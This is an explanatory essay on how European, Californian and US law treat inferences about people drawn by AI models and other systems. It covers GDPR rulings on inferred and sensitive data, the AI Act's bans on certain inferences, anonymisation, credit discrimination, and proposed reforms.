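In the European Union, a conclusion drawn about a person usually counts as personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whatever its source. In a 2023 case about a credit agency (C-487/21), the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes the results of processing, such as an assessment of someone's ability to pay. A stored note that a user lives in Melbourne is therefore personal data whether the user said so or a model inferred it. The user can ask for a copy and have errors corrected.

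Correction works better for facts than for judgements. If a company wrongly records that someone lives in Melbourne, they can send proof of an address in Brisbane. But if it records that they will probably miss a loan payment next year, no document can prove it wrong. The Court has also limited which judgements count as personal data. In 2014 it held that a Dutch immigration official's legal analysis of an application was not itself the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were.

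### Data that become sensitive

The GDPR forbids processing certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. The restricted categories include data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. They do not include sex, age, income or home town, which are among the attributes researchers most often ask models to infer.

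In C-184/20, decided in 2022, the head of a publicly funded Lithuanian organisation objected to a law that would have put his declaration of interests online, including his partner's name. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains that the Court treated publishing the name as processing sensitive data because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from it, even though the name is not inherently sensitive. The Court said that data can reveal such things indirectly, through "deduction or cross-referencing".

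This makes proxies a legal problem. Van Bael & Bellis's *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warns that deleting the sensitive columns from a database may not be enough, and that companies also have to check for proxies and inferences. The Court went further in 2023, when it held in a case about Meta that the prohibition applies even if the revealed information is wrong or the company did not want it. It went further again in 2024, when it held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data even though the customer might be buying it for someone else.

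On this reading, a hotel that stores a guest's request for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin" holds health data. A request for a plain refrigerator is harder to classify. It might raise the probability that the guest has diabetes from 0.5% to 3%, but the Court has not said how probable a conclusion must be before the data count as revealing it.

### The pending changes

The Digital Omnibus, a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR, but it is not yet law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament should agree its own position in February, and the two must then negotiate a common text.

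The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Council decided to keep the present one, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. A May draft from the Council of the EU, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), also did not change the list of sensitive categories, which would preserve the ruling in C-184/20.

That draft added an exception for sensitive data that get into an AI system or its training data by accident. A developer would have to try to keep such data out and erase any it found. If the developer could not erase the data, it would have to stop the system from using them to produce outputs. The exception did not cover sensitive data in users' prompts, which provide most of a chatbot's information about the user.

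The loudest argument is about training. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb says the Council's text would let companies use almost any personal data for AI by claiming a "legitimate interest", and calls this "digital expropriation". Rudl notes that people would keep a right to object. This dispute is mainly about what data a company may feed into a model, and much less about what the model may infer.

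### What an explanation has to contain

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect someone. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The rule can therefore apply to the company that makes the inference as well as the lender that acts on it.

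People subject to these decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit too low. The Court held that the credit agency had to explain, in terms she could understand, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the agency claimed that part of the explanation was a trade secret, it had to show that part to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interests against the agency's.

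An explanation of which input changed a decision can be accurate and still leave out an inferred attribute. Suppose a lender's model treats a landline and payment by cheque as signs of age. The lender could truthfully tell a rejected applicant that she would have been approved without the landline. She would learn which input mattered, but not that the model had probably used it to estimate her age.

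### Bans on the inference itself

The EU's AI Act goes further and prohibits drawing some conclusions. The bans below have applied since February 2025. Their wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text that includes this summer's changes.

| What the ban covers | Which data | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting individuals to infer their race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Biometric data, such as a face or voice | Generally, with exceptions for labelling lawfully acquired datasets and for law enforcement |
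| Inferring emotions | Biometric data, on the Commission's reading | Workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Scoring people over time on their behaviour or on "known, inferred or predicted" characteristics | Any | Where the score leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated context |

The first ban does not cover inferences from ordinary text. A company breaks it by working out someone's religion from a photograph of their face, but not by working it out from their emails, although the GDPR's rules on sensitive data still apply.

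The ban on inferring emotions is less clear, because its wording doesn't mention biometric data. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system does, and the Commission interprets the ban the same way in its guidelines of February 2025. The guidelines exclude software that infers emotion from what a person wrote, but include software that infers it from how they typed. So an employer may not use AI to detect anger in the tone of an employee's voice, but the ban would not stop the employer from using AI to detect anger in a transcript of the same call. The guidelines aren't binding, and a court could disagree.

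Only the ban on social scoring clearly covers text, and inferring a trait does not break that ban unless someone uses the resulting score to treat the person badly.

### Would a chat log count as anonymous?

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so companies have a strong reason to claim that their chat logs are anonymous. The main European guidance on anonymity is a 2014 opinion by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national privacy regulators. Its test is whether anyone can still single out a person in the data, link two records about the same person, or infer something about them. Inference here means deducing an attribute "with significant probability" from other attributes.

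This last criterion covers data that would pass a test of whether people can be identified. Suppose a hospital groups its records so that nobody can tell apart ten women of the same age and postcode. If all ten have diabetes, anyone who knows that a neighbour is in the group learns her diagnosis without knowing which record is hers.

The criterion would require much more than deleting names from chat logs. A company would have to run a capable model on the cleaned logs, prompt it to infer a range of attributes, and compare its guesses with what anyone could guess from the group's make-up. The donated ChatGPT histories would probably fail this test. About 76% of the users the model labelled as women were women, compared with 34% of all donors. To bring such figures down to the baseline, the company might have to rewrite the conversations so heavily that they were no longer much use.

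Read literally, though, the criterion has the same problem as Dalenius's standard, and even the study of smoking and cancer would fail it. The sensible reading counts only what the released records add about the people in them, but the opinion doesn't specify how much is "significant".

Cheap identification makes it harder for data to count as anonymous, even under the older tests. Under EU case law, as the Council of the EU recounts, the question is whether identifying someone would take a disproportionate amount of time, cost and labour. Companies can't safely assume that it would, now that a system like that of Lermen and colleagues can name a pseudonymous forum user for a few dollars. Under the May draft, Europe's data-protection authorities would issue a new opinion on anonymisation techniques.

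### Profiles in California, grounds for refusal in lending

California's privacy act explicitly counts inferences as personal information when they are drawn to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, intelligence or other traits. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that consumers can ask to see the inferences a company holds about them, including those it generated itself, but that the company need not reveal trade secrets such as its algorithm.

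The law covers an inference only if it is drawn "to create a profile." The attorney general's opinion gives the example of a business that works out a customer's full postcode to deliver a parcel, which would not count as profiling. A chatbot that answers one question by guessing that the user is in Melbourne might be exempt for the same reason, but one that saves the city to its memory probably would not be.

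California also lets consumers limit a company's use of sensitive information, but not if the company collects or processes it "without the purpose of inferring characteristics". This probably explains the very similar sentence in OpenAI's privacy policy. The rule depends on the company's purpose and, like that sentence, does not cover inferences from other data.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids US lenders to discriminate on the basis of race, sex, marital status, age and several other attributes, whether the applicant stated the attribute or the lender guessed it. A bank that infers from shopping records that an applicant is a woman and lowers her credit limit for that reason breaks the law, even if "sex" isn't listed as an input.

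Discrimination is hard to prove when training makes a model put extra weight on columns that vary with sex, because nobody has decided to treat women differently and there may be no document or line of code to show a court. Disparate impact liability, which covers discriminatory effects, was designed for such cases. The claimant first shows that a policy disadvantages a protected group. The company must then justify the policy by a business need, and it can still lose if a less discriminatory policy would have met that need.

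The federal government has been retreating from this kind of liability. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the rules under the lending act, moved to remove this liability from those rules, arguing that the act does not authorise it. Other laws still provide for it. Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991, and in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted it under housing law, which covers mortgages.

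States can also act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general had alleged that the lender's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. The case did not require proof that the model had estimated an applicant's race.

### Reasonable inferences or harmful uses?

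Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, argue that European law looks too hard at what goes into a system and too little at what comes out. They propose a new right that would cover "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage a reputation and are hard to verify. Before drawing one, a company would have to show that:

1. the data are an acceptable basis for this inference;
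2. the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision;
3. the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

People could then challenge an inference they thought unreasonable. The third condition alone would stop much of what models can be asked to do. A company that used GPT-3.5 to guess sexual orientation from dating profiles would have to defend a method that did worse than always answering "straight". The first condition could stop this use even if the method worked.

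Solove (2024), in *Data Is What Data Does*, wants the law to drop its special categories of sensitive data. So much ordinary data can reveal something sensitive that, he argues, these categories must either include nearly all data or draw arbitrary lines. They may also restrict harmless uses of sensitive data more strictly than harmful uses of ordinary data. He would regulate data according to how it is used and the harm or risk that use creates. A chatbot that inferred diabetes and suggested a suitable breakfast would face little restriction. An insurer that inferred diabetes from grocery receipts, which are not medical records, and raised someone's premium would face much more.

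After C-184/20, Solove's account of the problem is hard to dispute, but his remedy has drawbacks. A rule against collecting data about religion is easy to understand and applies before anyone is hurt, whereas "harm" and "risk" have to be judged case by case, often for data whose later uses nobody can foresee. "Reasonable" and "acceptable" also need case-by-case judgement, so a company that wants to comply would not know in advance whether 80% accuracy was enough, or for which inferences.

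Companies also object that justifying an inference would expose their methods. The procedure in C-203/22 largely answers this, because a court can examine a trade secret without publishing it. Free-speech law is a more serious obstacle in the United States. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for marketing, and said that creating and disseminating information is speech. A law that forbade a chatbot to state where someone probably lives might fail for the same reason. A law against refusing them a loan on that basis is much less likely to be struck down, because it regulates the refusal.

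### Checking for bias needs the attribute

Strict rules on sensitive data can also keep a discriminatory model from being discovered, because nearly every test for proxies needs data on people whose sensitive attribute the auditor knows. Such tests matter because, in the experiments in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025), proxies combined with biased outcome records led to more discrimination than a shortage of training data about the disadvantaged group did.

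EU law now allows such checks more widely. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that has become law, extends an exception that previously covered only providers of high-risk AI systems. Providers and deployers of any AI system or model may now process sensitive data to find and correct bias. The Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be necessary, but the legislators restored the test of "strict necessity", as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. A company must first show that other data, including synthetic data, would not work. It must also restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

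The exception permits these checks but does not require them. If a company infers its customers' ethnicity from their surnames, the estimates are themselves sensitive data under C-184/20, so the same conditions should apply. In the United States, federal rules generally forbid lenders to ask applicants for their race or sex outside mortgage lending, which is why Goldman Sachs could say it had no information about the sex of Apple Card applicants.

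### Which rules could bind a general-purpose model?

Rules about decisions are the easiest to enforce. If a bank screens loan applicants with a chatbot, a regulator can compare who got loans without knowing what the model represents internally. The bank can't excuse a discriminatory refusal on the grounds that the model also has other uses.

Rights over stored inferences should work too. A memory entry or an age estimate attached to an account is a record that a user can request and a regulator can inspect. Wachter and Mittelstadt's three conditions would suit memory and age-estimation features, since a company builds them for a stated purpose and could test their accuracy beforehand. But the conditions would not work for the inferences a model makes while writing a single reply, because there are too many to justify one by one and most leave no record.

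The rule in C-184/20 is the broadest and the hardest to apply in full. Almost any long conversation could reveal something about a user's health, beliefs or sexuality, and a chatbot's developer can't stop users from typing such things. Regulators could require the developer to get explicit consent from users, but not from the friends and relatives they write about. Regulators will probably focus on companies that seek out, store or act on sensitive conclusions, which would bring European practice closer to what Solove recommends without changing the text of the law.

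The AI Act's bans are easiest to enforce against a product sold to read employees' emotions. They also cover use, so an employer can break the law by using a general-purpose model to read employees' emotions from webcam footage, even if the developer never intended that use.

Hardly any of these rules reach a private person who pastes a stranger's comments into a chatbot. The AI Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, exempts people who use AI for purely personal activities from the duties of deployers, and the GDPR has a similar exemption. Laws against stalking may apply to what the person does next. Until then, the main restraint is the chatbot company's policy, which doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded model at home.
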